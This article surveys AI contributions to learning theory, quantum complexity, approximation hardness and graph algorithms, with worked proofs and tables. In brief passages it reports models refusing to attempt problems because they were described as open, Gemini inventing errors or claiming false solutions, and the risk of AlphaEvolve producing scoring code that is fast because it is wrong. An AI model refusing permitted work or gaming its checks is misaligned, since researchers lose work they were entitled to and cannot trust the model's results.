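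The weights come from a small set of labeled examples. Starting from equal weights, the compressor repeatedly finds the sample point on which the vote does worst and reduces the weight of the rules that get it wrong. After about d log d rounds, the vote labels the whole sample correctly. The compressor keeps the examples it used, and the reconstructor uses them to repeat the calculation.

The hard part is choosing the unlabeled points so that some weighting of the voters has an error of at most 1/4 on every sample point. Each round of the proof adds about d log d points and increases the entropy of the cells by at least a fixed amount. This entropy measures how evenly the rules are spread over the cells. It can't exceed the logarithm of the number of cells, so the process ends after about d log d rounds, for a total of about d² log² d points.

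Cai and colleagues state that Cogentic, a system of agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon, found the result autonomously. Few people were better placed to judge the proof than two of the paper's coauthors, Warmuth, who introduced sample compression with Littlestone, and Moran, who shared the previous record. The theorem limits only the number of examples kept, so computing the compression may still take a very long time.

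### Regret bounds and other results of 2026

In online learning, data arrive one round at a time. The usual measure of performance is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice.

*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) gives a dated account of work on a regret bound. In July and August, the researchers worked with GPT-5.6 Sol to prove that the regret of an adapted version of an existing algorithm grows at most like T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. On September 6, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change involving "follow the perturbed leader", a method that adds random noise to the record so far and then picks whatever looks best. The paper uses the changed version, and the researchers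 completed its proof in further exchanges with the model.

The models' contributions vary a lot between papers. For *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026), an automated system based on Gemini 4 produced the whole proof, and Lean checked all the results. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies a problem also relevant to learning-theoretic approaches to AI alignment. The researchers proved a regret bound of order T^(2/3) over T rounds mostly by themselves, and GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve it to order √T.

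Repairing the AI's suggestions was sometimes a large part of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a central step for *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026), but its first version required exponentially many oracle calls and worked for only one measure of error. More prompting solved the first problem, and the researchers solved the second and found a much shorter proof. *Relatively Smart II* (2026) reports that several of GPT-5.6's suggestions had substantive flaws.

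Earlier models were less useful. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) shows by counterexample that the learning algorithm AdaBoost does not always settle into a cycle, a question that had been open for more than a decade. Single prompts to three models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 regularly refused because it recognized the problem as open, and Gemini Deep Think often claimed solutions but could find the mistake immediately afterwards. The researchers made progress only with a more elaborate workflow.

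### Does this field have fewer results?

Learning theory had few prominent AI results before the second half of 2026, but it is hard to show that it lags behind other fields. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, searched 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 for statements that AI had contributed to the mathematics. They found such statements in 5.35 percent of papers in statistics theory, the closest category to learning theory in their survey, compared with 2.86 percent in optimization and 11.74 percent in combinatorics. They mention community norms and disclosure as possible reasons for the differences, but their data can't separate these from how well AI works in each field. The survey also misses much of learning theory, because researchers often file it under computer science.

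Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *VALG* that learning theory may be difficult for AI because its questions often leave open what to assume about the data, what the algorithm may see and how to measure error. Researchers therefore develop the setup, the theorem and the proof together, and a system that is allowed to change the assumptions can easily end up answering a different question. They built a system that tracks these changes and ran it on nine subproblems from five open problems posed at COLT in 2026. According to the system's internal review, two runs produced theorems that answered the original subproblem. The other seven produced special cases, results about restricted methods, or theorems with additional assumptions.

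## Quantum complexity: one step of a QMA proof in 2025, a whole theorem in 2026

Quantum complexity theory studies what quantum computers can solve and check efficiently. In September 2025, GPT-5 supplied one function for a proof by Scott Aaronson and Freek Witteveen. In August 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's complete proof of a theorem that Henry Yuen had worked towards for a couple of years as a graduate student. Both results concern amplification, which means making a test more reliable by repeating or modifying it.

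### Completeness, soundness and amplification

QMA stands for Quantum Merlin–Arthur and is the quantum counterpart of NP. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but may lie, wants to convince Arthur that the answer to some question is yes. He sends Arthur a quantum state, called the witness. Arthur tests it on a quantum computer in polynomial time, then accepts or rejects.

Completeness is the probability that Arthur accepts a valid witness when the answer is yes. Soundness is the highest probability, over all possible states, that Arthur accepts when the answer is no. The usual definition of QMA requires a completeness of at least 2/3 and a soundness of at most 1/3.

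These two numbers are only conventions, because Arthur can reduce his chance of error by repeating the test. If Merlin sends 101 copies of a valid witness and Arthur goes by the majority of 101 tests, he wrongly rejects less than one time in a thousand. The error shrinks exponentially with more copies but never reaches zero. Researchers have long asked whether every problem in QMA has a test with completeness exactly 1. In 2008, Aaronson proved that black-box procedures, which run Arthur's original test without using any knowledge of how it works, can't achieve this in general.

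In June 2025, Stacey Jeffery and Witteveen described a black-box procedure with a doubly exponentially small completeness error, 1/2^(2^r), in *QMA = QMA1 with an infinite counter*. For r = 10, this error is about 10⁻³⁰⁸, whereas an error of 1/2^r is about one in a thousand. After Witteveen gave a talk on the result in August, Aaronson asked him whether a triply exponentially small error might be possible. *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (Aaronson and Witteveen, 2025) proves that no black-box procedure can do better than doubly exponential.

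### The step that held up the proof

In the proof, Arthur has a black box that rotates a qubit by an unknown angle θ. The answer is yes if θ is within 60 degrees of 0, and no if it is within 60 degrees of 180. A standard test with one query accepts with probability (1 + cos θ)/2, which is at least 3/4 if the answer is yes and at most 1/4 if it is no. So the problem is in QMA, and Arthur doesn't need a witness. The remaining question is how close to 1 a better test can bring the acceptance probability when the answer is yes.

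Suppose a test makes t queries and uses a witness of m qubits. For each angle θ, an N × N matrix E(θ), where N = 2^m, describes the test. The largest eigenvalue of E(θ) is the probability that Arthur accepts the best possible witness, and the entries are sums of sines and cosines of multiples of θ, up to 2tθ. Aaronson and Witteveen had to show that the largest eigenvalue can't be below 1/3 for all no-angles and also, say, triply exponentially close to 1 for all yes-angles.

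If N were 1, known theorems would be enough, because a polynomial of low degree can't be almost perfectly flat on one range and change a lot elsewhere. But the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of polynomials is usually not a polynomial, or even a quotient of two. Take the 2 × 2 matrix with first row (3 + 2cos θ)/6, 1/6 and second row 1/6, 1/2. Its eigenvalues are

(3 + cos θ ± √(1 + cos²θ))/6,

and the theorems don't cover the square root.

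### The trace of an inverse

GPT-5 suggested studying the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the inverse of I − E(θ), where I is the identity matrix. In terms of the eigenvalues λ₁, ..., λ_N of E(θ),

tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = 1/(1 − λ₁) + 1/(1 − λ₂) + ... + 1/(1 − λ_N).

If the largest eigenvalue is extremely close to 1, its term is very large, and so is the sum. Adding the terms cancels the square roots. In the 2 × 2 example, the trace is 6(3 − cos θ)/(4 − 3cos θ).

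| θ | Largest eigenvalue | Other eigenvalue | Trace of the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.902 | 0.431 | 12.00 |
| 90° | 0.667 | 0.333 | 4.50 |
| 180° | 0.569 | 0.098 | 3.43 |

At θ = 0°, the largest eigenvalue alone contributes 10.2 of the 12.

For larger matrices, Cramer's rule expresses each entry of the inverse as a quotient of determinants. The trace is therefore a rational function, and its degree d is at most a constant times Nt. If Arthur's error in the yes-case is at most δ, the trace is at least 1/δ at every yes-angle. At every no-angle, every eigenvalue is at most 1/3, so each term is at most 3/2 and the trace is at most 1.5N.

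A theorem that Gončar published in 1969 limits how different the two ranges can be. The smallest value of a rational function on one range is at most e^(Cd) times its largest value on the other, where C depends only on the ranges. Hence

1/δ ≤ 1.5N·e^(Cd).

d grows in proportion to N, which is exponential in the number of qubits, so δ can't be smaller than doubly exponentially small.

Soundness has a stricter limit, since the error in the no-case can't be smaller than exponentially small. The proof for this case uses the trace of E(θ) itself, whose degree doesn't depend on N. Intuitively, the limits differ because high completeness requires only one eigenvalue close to 1, while low soundness requires all N to be close to 0.

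### Nine prompts in half an hour

Aaronson listed the prompts in a comment under *The QMA Singularity*. In the first two he asked about rational functions, and in the third he introduced the matrix. GPT-5's first answer took five minutes and was confident and plausible but wrong. Its early bounds did not depend on the size of the matrix. Aaronson replied that this contradicted Jeffery and Witteveen's procedure. In the next prompt he added that if the size didn't matter, Arthur wouldn't need a witness, which was known to be false.

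By the seventh prompt, Aaronson was asking for references for a bound of the right form. The references GPT-5 gave covered only rational functions, and in the eighth prompt he objected that the largest eigenvalue is not a rational function. GPT-5 proposed a function that worked only after this objection. The exchange took about half an hour, and the two researchers could easily check the result without AI. A footnote in their paper credits GPT-5 with the idea of using this function together with a bound on the growth of rational functions.

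Aaronson was fairly sure that he and Witteveen would have solved the problem in a week or two. Several readers thought even that estimate gave the AI too much credit. The function is a standard tool in random matrix theory, and Sasho Nikolov pointed out that Batson, Spielman and Srivastava had used it for almost the same purpose, to control how close the largest eigenvalue of a matrix gets to 1. Aaronson then added a note to the post saying that the suggestion should have been obvious to him and Witteveen, but that an AI that can fill in such gaps is still very valuable.

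Within two days, a reader named Phillip Harris found a better function, the determinant of I − E(θ). It is the product of all the factors 1 − λ, and in the 2 × 2 example it equals (4 − 3cos θ)/18. Because the determinant is a polynomial, the proof no longer needs Gončar's theorem. Using it should also allow the no-case to consist of a single angle, which the paper had left open, because a low-degree polynomial that is tiny on a whole range can't have a sharp spike at one point outside it. Aaronson offered to make Harris a coauthor of a revised version, and Harris accepted and asked whether this meant that GPT-5 would have been a coauthor too.

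GPT-5 contributed a known tool that the two authors had not thought of, but only after an expert had ruled out its mistakes and told it what was missing.

### Games for two players who can't communicate

The August 2026 theorem is about games in which a referee sends one question to each of two players, Alice and Bob, and decides from their answers whether they win. The referee draws the pair of questions from a known distribution. The players can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once they have their questions. The value of a game is the players' highest possible probability of winning. The entangled value is their highest possible probability of winning if they may also share an entangled quantum state and measure their halves of it.

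In the CHSH game, two players each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. To win, their answers must differ if both received a 1 and match otherwise. They can win at most 75 percent of the time without entanglement and about 85.4 percent with it.

Suppose the referee plays n copies of a game at once, with independent questions, and the players win only if they win every copy. If the value of one copy is v, they can win with probability vⁿ by treating the copies separately. They can sometimes do much better, because each player sees all of their own questions before answering any.

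Uriel Feige's game is a simple example. Each player receives a random bit, and they win if both name the same player and state that player's bit correctly. Without entanglement, the value is 1/2, since one player always has to guess the other's bit. With two copies, they can agree to name Alice in the first and Bob in the second, and both assume that Alice's first bit equals Bob's second. This is true half the time, in which case they win both copies, and otherwise they lose both. So the value of two copies is still 1/2 rather than 1/4, as *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) explains.

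Entanglement doesn't remove this effect. According to *Guess your neighbor's input* (2025), the entangled value of Feige's game is 9/16 for one copy and 1/2 for two, which is more than (9/16)², or about 0.32. But *Strong Parallel Repetition Theorem for Quantum XOR Proof Systems* (2006) proves that entangled values multiply exactly for games like CHSH, where each player answers with one bit and only whether the bits agree matters.

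### From polynomial to exponential decay

Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that if the value of one copy of a game is below 1 and the players share no entanglement, the value of n copies falls exponentially in n. For entangled players, nobody had proved that the value of such games even tends to zero as n grows. *A parallel repetition theorem for all entangled games* (Yuen, 2016) proved that it does, with a bound proportional to n^(−1/4) log n. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes sixteen times as many copies.

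Let 1 − ε be the entangled value of one copy, and let K be the number of possible pairs of answers. The new theorem, which Weisstein, in *Quantum Parallel Repetition*, states in full, is that the entangled value of n copies is at most

exp(−c·ε¹³n/(ε + ln K))

for some constant c > 0 that is the same for all games. Halving this bound takes a fixed number of additional copies, however many there are already.

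The theorem matters more for answering a basic question than for its applications. Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen had already shown how to modify any game so that its entangled value falls exponentially under repetition. In 2016, Yuen wrote that this effectively settled the matter for applications.

### The idea of the proof

The model's proof, like Yuen's, is by contradiction. Suppose the players win all n copies more often than the bound allows. Then there is a small set of copies such that, if the players win all of them, they win a randomly chosen other copy with probability above 1 − ε/2. Otherwise one could keep adding copies that the players often lose, and their chance of winning all n would fall below the assumed value.

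Two players who face only one copy of the game could try to exploit this by pretending that their copy is one of the n, in a run where they have already won every copy in the small set. If this worked, they would win with probability above 1 − ε, which is impossible because 1 − ε is the maximum. They would need the entangled state that such a run would have left them with, but that state can depend on both questions, and each player knows only one.

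In the classical version of the argument, it is enough to check that what each player holds depends very little on the other's question. Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, gives an example, adapted from Chailloux and Scarpa, of why this fails for quantum states. Suppose the players need the state (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2 when both questions are 1 and (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 otherwise. Each player's half looks the same in all cases. But if the players could prepare these states, suitable measurements would give them different answers exactly when both questions are 1. They would then win the CHSH game every time, which is impossible because quantum players can win at most 85.4 percent of the time.

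The proof therefore has to show that the required state is close to one that Alice can describe from her question alone, and to one that Bob can describe from his. A sampling method by Dinur, Steurer and Vidick then lets the players prepare approximately the right state from entanglement they shared in advance. Yuen could prove this closeness only when the probability of winning all n copies is at least about 1 over a power of n, so his bound was polynomial.

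OpenAI's model found a stronger estimate. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (Song, 2026) summarizes it as a bound of 32η on the mean squared distance between the two descriptions. Here η is the logarithm of 1/p plus the logarithm of the number of possible answers in the small set, all divided by the number of remaining copies, where p is the probability of winning the small set. Because η depends on p only through its logarithm, p can be exponentially small in n while η stays small, which makes an exponential bound possible.

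The model builds the descriptions from resolvents. A resolvent is the inverse of a matrix shifted by a multiple of the identity, such as (I − E(θ))⁻¹ in the QMA proof. The new proof reveals the questions of the other copies step by step and bounds each change in the descriptions by a change in entropy. The sum of the entropy changes is limited, so they must be small on average.

### Better exponents and a different proof

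The exponent 13 comes mostly from the sampling method. If two descriptions are a distance t apart, the method can make an error of about t^(1/6), which here is about η^(1/12). Keeping this below ε requires η to be below about ε¹², and choosing the small set contributes another factor of ε. The method sorts the coefficients of a quantum state into bins with sharp edges, so two nearly equal coefficients can end up in different bins. By August 12, Song had reduced the exponent to 3 by using smoothly overlapping bins instead and estimating the losing probability more carefully. For a game with entangled value 0.9, this lowers the number of copies needed for a given guarantee by a factor of about ten billion, ignoring constants. A result of Kempe and Regev implies that no exponent below 2 can hold for all games.

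Another AI model, Claude Fable, soon proved exponential decay too. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Levent Alpöge as saying that Fable solved five of OpenAI's ten problems in 24 hours, including this one, from a generic prompt and without internet access. The proof that Anthropic published, *Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games*, takes a different approach, starting from Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen's theorem about anchored games, in which the referee randomly replaces some questions with a blank and counts every copy with a blank as won.

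The proof uses any strategy for the original game to construct a family of strategies for the anchored game. Their winning probability is a polynomial in a parameter B. By the known theorem, this polynomial is exponentially small for B between 0 and 3/5, and at B = 1 it is at least as large as the probability of winning the original game. The rest of the proof shows that the polynomial can't grow much between 3/5 and 1. As in the QMA proof, the crucial step is to bound how fast a function of limited degree can grow outside a range where its size is already bounded.

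Alpöge's experiment is good evidence that a second model could produce such a proof without help. It is weaker evidence that Fable would have found one first, because OpenAI's announcement had already shown which problems models could solve.

### What the models supplied and how people checked it

| | QMA amplification, September 2025 | Parallel repetition, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Aaronson's question to Witteveen | OpenAI, from known open problems |
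| Model's contribution | One function and the type of theorem to apply to it | The whole argument and its formalization in Lean |
| People's contribution | The rest of the proof and the correction of wrong answers | The manuscript, written with the same model |
| Check | By hand | Lean |

OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions to all ten problems would have cost about $2,000 in total. That figure excludes the major problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness but attributes the mathematical arguments to the model, saying that claiming human authorship would misrepresent their origin.

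The same release contained two other results in complexity theory. One shows that the closest vector problem, which is important for post-quantum cryptography, is hard to approximate even within a polynomial factor. The other gives lower bounds on the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, was most excited about the permanent, but two readers objected that the proofs apply decades-old methods. One of them also objected that the paper explains these methods at length without proper credit.

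### Henry Yuen's reaction

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes "a complicated mix of feelings" the day after the announcement. The polynomial bound from 2016 was among the work he was proudest of, and the struggle to prove it had taught him that he could solve hard problems. He had always meant to return to the exponential version, and a month earlier he had tried GPT-5.5 on it without much progress.

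Yuen was gratified that the new proof starts where his own had stopped. Because it had been formalized in Lean, he presumed it was correct, but he didn't yet understand it. He thought checking the calculations might take an afternoon and would still not explain why anyone would have tried this approach. The model's account of its reasoning jumps from the problem statement to the resolvent. Yuen spent about an hour asking ChatGPT whether the idea belongs to a broader theory and found the answers frustrating.

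He also criticized the manuscript for elaborating on routine preparations and then introducing the crucial construction in its fourth section as if it were the obvious thing to do. When people write like this, he wonders what they are trying to hide. Checking the proof in Lean removes the suspicion that it is wrong, but doesn't help a reader who wants to use the idea elsewhere.

Jain's October paper partly provides the explanation Yuen was missing, though for a different proof. It uses Song's sampling method but replaces the resolvents with relative entropy, a standard measure of how different two states are. Before introducing the quantity the proof depends on, Jain tries several simpler candidates and shows with small examples why each fails. The resulting bound has the same exponent, 3, as Song's.

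Yuen was in awe of the result and hoped AI would soon answer other questions he had thought about for years. But he has only a handful of favorite problems, and he wondered what he would do once AI had solved them all, since new favorites are not easy to find.

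## Approximation, streaming and graph algorithms: Google's case studies and AlphaEvolve

Aaronson got a usable idea from GPT-5 by correcting its answers in conversation. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes 17 case studies of similar work with Google's models. Most are in theoretical computer science, including several on streaming algorithms, which process data as it arrives without storing all of it. The researchers mainly used an internal version of Gemini Deep Think that explores several lines of proof at once and runs a long series of checks on its answer. Another group at Google used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes search programs and ordinary code scores what they find.

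### Working with Gemini in conversation

A single prompt rarely solves a deep problem, according to Woodruff and colleagues. Researchers usually gave the model a paper, split the problem into lemmas and pointed out specific mistakes, such as a wrong constant or an invalid assumption. For one proof, they worked in a code editor with a built-in model. For a physics problem about cosmic strings, a program ran the model's code, compared its formulas with numerical values and sent error messages back to the model so it could discard wrong derivations without human help.

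Some of the best ideas came from other fields. A Steiner tree is the shortest network that connects a set of points, and it may add extra junctions. Proving one conjecture required showing that a certain rearrangement of the points never makes this network longer. The rearrangement doesn't increase the distance between any two points, but it doesn't determine where the junctions should go. Gemini used Kirszbraun's extension theorem, which guarantees that the junctions can be repositioned without increasing any distance.

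The model sometimes avoided theorems like this one because they were not elementary. It also refused to attempt some problems because the paper in its prompt described them as open. Giving it only the definitions and the statement, without the paper, usually helped in both cases. Since the collection consists of successful collaborations, it doesn't show how often such work fails.

### A counterexample with three items

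In one case, Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Vahab Mirrokni gave Gemini a 2015 paper by Korula and colleagues and, with a single prompt, got it to find and solve an open question from the paper.

The paper studies a problem in which items arrive one at a time in random order and an algorithm must permanently assign each to one of several agents. The agents' valuations are submodular, meaning an item never adds more value to a collection than to a subset of that collection. The greedy algorithm gives each item to the agent who gains most from it. Korula and colleagues proved that it achieves at least 0.5052 of the best possible total value on average, and conjectured an inequality that would raise this guarantee to 0.567.

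The inequality compares moving an item to the end of the arrival order with leaving it in place and adding a copy at the end. The conjecture was that the copies bring no more value than the moved items, averaged over all orders and summed over all items. This is plausible because the agent who already has the original gains nothing from a copy.

Gemini's counterexample has three items and two agents:

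| Items | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10.1 | 10 |
| b | 10.1 | 7 |
| c | 10.1 | 11 |
| a, b | 15.2 | 17 |
| a, c | 20.2 | 16 |
| b, c | 20.2 | 16 |
| a, b, c | 25.3 | 21 |

If a or b arrives last, it adds 5.1, and if c arrives last, it adds 10.1. The moved items therefore bring 20.3 in total. What the copies bring depends on the order:

| Order | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Value of copies of a, b, c | Total |
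|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a, c | b | 10, 5.1, 9 | 24.1 |
| b, a, c | b, c | a | 5.1, 7, 6 | 18.1 |
| the other four | a, b | c | 5, 5, 10.1 | 20.1 |

The average over all six orders is about 20.43, so the conjecture is false. Gemini chose the question, built the example and did the arithmetic, which the researchers then checked.

The counterexample rules out only one way of proving that the greedy algorithm achieves 0.567. It doesn't show that the algorithm falls short of that figure, and it doesn't affect the proof of 0.5052. It is also small enough that an ordinary computer search might have found it, if someone had thought to run one.

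### A flaw in a cryptography preprint

Woodruff and colleagues also used Gemini to look for flaws in a preprint by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev about SNARGs, short proofs that let a weak device such as a phone quickly check the result of a long computation on a server. Guan and Yogev claimed to have built SNARGs for every problem in NP from a single standard assumption, learning with errors. Cryptographers had sought such a construction for decades.

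When simply asked to check a proof, Gemini often gave superficial reviews or invented errors. The researchers therefore told it to write a review, look for mistakes in that review, revise it, and repeat the cycle. In the final review, Gemini identified a mismatch between a definition and the construction that was supposed to satisfy it.

The construction used random numbers to compress a long proof into a short digest. The definition required two proofs that agree on a certain part to have the same digest for every choice of random numbers, but the construction guaranteed this only with high probability. An exception that occurs once in a billion cases is harmless if the numbers are picked at random, but a cheating prover could search for the exception and use it to get a false statement accepted.

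Two outside cryptographers confirmed that the flaw was fatal. They noted that the review also contained less relevant objections, so an expert still had to pick out the one that mattered. Guan and Yogev, whose preprint contained the flaw, became coauthors of the chapter about it.

### From one gadget to a theorem for all sizes

MAX-3-CUT is the problem of seating wedding guests at three tables to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. MAX-4-CUT is the same problem with four tables. Known polynomial-time algorithms guarantee 83.6 percent of the maximum number of separated pairs for three tables and 85.7 percent for four. A hardness result shows that guaranteeing more than a certain percentage is NP-hard, and the result is stronger when that percentage is lower.

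In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve to look for such results. For three tables, they started from a theorem by Johan Håstad about equations like x + y + z = 1, where each variable is 0, 1 or 2 and only the remainder after division by 3 counts. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all equations can hold at once from systems in which no assignment satisfies much more than a third, the fraction that random guessing satisfies on average.

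A gadget translates one equation into a small seating problem. AlphaEvolve's gadget for x + y + z = 0 has nine guests. Three represent the variables, and each one's table number is the value of its variable. The other six form a ring. Each ring guest is an enemy of both neighbors and of two variable guests. Going around the ring, the variable guest who is not an enemy is x, y, z, x, y, z. There are 18 pairs of enemies.

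The equation holds exactly when the variable guests sit all at one table or all at different tables.

- If they share a table, the ring guests can alternate between the other two tables, which separates all 18 pairs.
- If they sit at three different tables, each ring guest can join the variable guest they get on with. This also separates all 18 pairs.
- If x and y share a table and z sits elsewhere, the four ring guests who get on with x or y have enemies at both tables. Sending all four to the third table puts two pairs of ring neighbors together, and no other plan does better. The host can separate at most 16 pairs.

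The translation of a whole system uses a single guest for each variable and new ring guests for each equation. Ring guests from different equations are never enemies, so the host's total is the sum of the gadgets' totals. The gadget is the same however many equations there are, so a check of nine guests can support a theorem about weddings of any size.

Equations with 1 or 2 on the right are harder to translate because the table numbers matter. For example, guests at tables 0, 0 and 1 satisfy x + y + z = 1, but swapping the numbers of tables 0 and 1 changes the sum to 2. AlphaEvolve's gadgets for these equations therefore include reference guests, shared by the whole wedding, who identify the tables. With all the gadgets in place, the host can separate about 57/62 of all pairs if almost all equations can hold, but at most about 55/62 if only a third can. An algorithm that always achieved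 more than 55/57 of the best total, or 96.5 percent, could distinguish these two cases, so guaranteeing that much is NP-hard.

This was the best result from gadgets for MAX-3-CUT, but not the best overall. Austrin, O'Donnell, Tan and Wright had reached 16/17, or 94.1 percent, in 2012 by starting from a problem designed for the purpose. AlphaEvolve did improve the record for MAX-4-CUT, but only from 98.8 to 98.7 percent.

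It also found a gadget for the traveling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The new gadget adds 10 to the trip's length if an equation holds and at least 11 if it doesn't, compared with 13 and 14 for the previous gadget. As a result, it is NP-hard to guarantee a trip less than 111/110 times as long as the shortest; the previous bound was 117/116. Nagda and colleagues first had to reorganize the existing proof so that a program could score this gadget separately from the rest.

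### Why the checking had to be faster

AlphaEvolve used its language model to rewrite a program that searches for gadgets, rather than to propose gadgets directly. The first program started with a random network, changed it at random for up to 1,000 seconds and kept any improvement. AlphaEvolve ran each new program and scored its best gadget. It then showed the model a selection of earlier programs with their scores and asked for a better program.

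Scoring a gadget means finding the best way to divide its vertices into groups. The final gadget for MAX-4-CUT has 19 vertices, which can be divided into four groups in about 275 billion ways. Even for MAX-3-CUT, which uses three groups, the search slowed down badly at 11 vertices, although larger gadgets gave better results for some equations.

Nagda and colleagues therefore used AlphaEvolve to speed up the scoring program too. The new version for four tables discards whole groups of plans that can't beat the best one so far. It takes about a second per gadget, which is about 10,000 times faster than the old version.

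AlphaEvolve could have produced a scoring program that was fast because it was wrong, so the researchers tested each version on artificial examples and had a second language model review the code. Either safeguard alone let some wrong programs through, but people who inspected the results found the two together sufficient. The theorems don't depend on the fast programs, because the researchers checked the final gadgets by going through every seating plan.

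### Random networks and a failed search

Nagda and colleagues also used single finite objects to study random networks in which every vertex has three or four neighbors. They asked how low an upper limit an efficient algorithm can prove on the fraction of edges that run between two groups of vertices, however the vertices are split. The algorithm may return no limit for a few networks, but every limit it returns must be correct.

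A cut splits a network into groups, and a large cut has a high fraction of its edges running between them. Kunisky and Yu conjectured that no efficient algorithm can prove an upper limit on this fraction for random networks that is below what some Ramanujan graph achieves. Ramanujan graphs are regular networks that look as random as possible by a standard measure based on eigenvalues. If the conjecture is true, a single Ramanujan graph with a large cut gives a lower bound on the limits that efficient algorithms can prove for random networks of every size.

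AlphaEvolve searched for a graph and a cut at the same time, because checking a given cut is quick but finding the largest one is slow. It did the same for independent sets, which are sets of vertices with no edges between them. The graphs it found have up to 163 vertices, compared with 12 in earlier work. The researchers improved the upper bounds themselves.

| Lowest limit an efficient algorithm can prove | Earlier range | New range |
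|---|---|---|
| Cut, three neighbors | 0.944–0.971 | 0.944–0.953 |
| Cut, four neighbors | 0.875–0.933 | 0.911–0.916 |
| Independent set, three neighbors | 0.458–0.485 | 0.472–0.476 |
| Independent set, four neighbors | 0.428–0.464 | 0.454–0.457 |

AlphaEvolve sometimes failed even when candidate solutions could be checked quickly. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Checking one is easy, but AlphaEvolve could not find one with 668 rows, then the smallest open case. It could not even reproduce the known example with 428 rows, whose construction is on the internet.

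### A gadget that AlphaEvolve's score would have rejected

Nagda and colleagues expected that improving on AlphaEvolve's results would generally require methods other than gadgets. A year later, Ni worked with Claude and used gadgets to improve on AlphaEvolve's result in *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut* (2026).

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Ni |
|---|---|---|---|
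| MAX-3-CUT | 94.1% | 96.5% | 27/29, or 93.1% |
| MAX-4-CUT | 98.8% | 98.7% | 45/47, or 95.7% |

MAX-3-CUT asks how to divide a graph's vertices into three sets so that the total weight of the edges between different sets is as large as possible. The proof keeps AlphaEvolve's ring gadget and replaces the others with one that has only four vertices. Three of them represent variables and are joined to one another by edges of weight 1. The fourth is joined to each of those three by an edge of weight 3. If exactly two variable vertices are in the same set, the maximum cut weight is 11 out of 12. Otherwise, it is 9.

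Exactly two share a table when x + y + z is 1 or 2. The gadget can't distinguish these two sums, so AlphaEvolve's scoring rule, which scored the gadget for each type of equation separately, would have rejected it. But swapping the values 1 and 2 in an assignment also swaps the sums 1 and 2. Håstad's theorem applies to every assignment, so it also limits how many equations the swapped one can satisfy.

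Suppose each right-hand side appears in a third of the equations, and count every pair in the ring gadget twice. If almost all equations hold, the average per equation is close to (36 + 11 + 11)/3 = 58/3. In general, the average starts at (32 + 9 + 9)/3 = 50/3. Each equation that the original assignment satisfies adds 2 points to the total, and so does each equation that the swapped assignment satisfies. If each assignment satisfies at most about a third of the equations, the average is at most about 50/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 18. Dividing 18 by 58/3 gives 27/29.

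By Ni's account, Claude proposed the swap, ran the searches, found the proofs and drafted the paper, while Ni set the goals, chose which directions to pursue and verified the content. Claude also produced a computer-checked proof that no gadget for these equations, whatever its size, can get below 27/29 with this kind of analysis. AlphaEvolve had searched for the best gadget under a rule that people had fixed, and the improvement came from changing that rule. Both bounds for MAX-3-CUT are still well above the 83.6 percent that known algorithms guarantee. Ni notes that this guarantee is optimal if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026.

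### Electrical flows

Other results have no score for a search to improve. For example, in May 2026 Gurel-Gurevich, Nachmias and Sachdeva published *A Tight Bound on Localization of Electrical Flows*, which contains a proof that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro first generated. Sachdeva had earlier helped Nagda and colleagues with gadgets and scoring programs.

Suppose every edge of a network is a one-ohm resistor, and a current of one ampere enters at one end of an edge and leaves at the other. In a triangle, two thirds of the current takes the direct edge and one third goes through the other two. The currents add up to 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, which is the average length of the current's path. In a network with m edges, this length can be as large as √m for a few edges. The question is how large it can be on average over all edges.

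Schild, Rao and Srivastava (2017), in *Localization of Electrical Flows*, proved an upper bound of order log² n for n vertices and used it to choose routes through a network. *Optimal Electrical Oblivious Routing on Expanders* (2024) gives a better bound for well-connected networks. The new bound is 2 ln n for every network, or about 28 for a million vertices. Known examples show that only the constant 2 could still be improved.

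The proof replaces electricity with heat. It places one unit of heat at a vertex v and lets it spread along the edges. Let μ(x) be the number of edges at x divided by 2m, and let h(x) be the heat at x divided by μ(x). Over time, h approaches 1 everywhere. By a standard identity, one can recover the currents by adding up differences in heat over all times, so it is enough to bound those differences. At every moment,

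(Σ |h(x) − h(y)|)² ≤ m · Σ (h(x) − h(y))(log h(x) − log h(y)),

where both sums run over all edges xy. The sum on the right is the rate at which the relative entropy of the heat, a measure of how unevenly it is spread, is falling. The relative entropy starts at −log μ(v) and ends at 0, so over all time the right-hand side adds up to −m log μ(v).

The average of −log μ(v) over all starting vertices, weighted by μ(v), is the entropy of μ, which is at most log n. The identity contributes a factor of 2, so the path lengths for all m edges add up to at most 2m log n, and their average is at most 2 log n.

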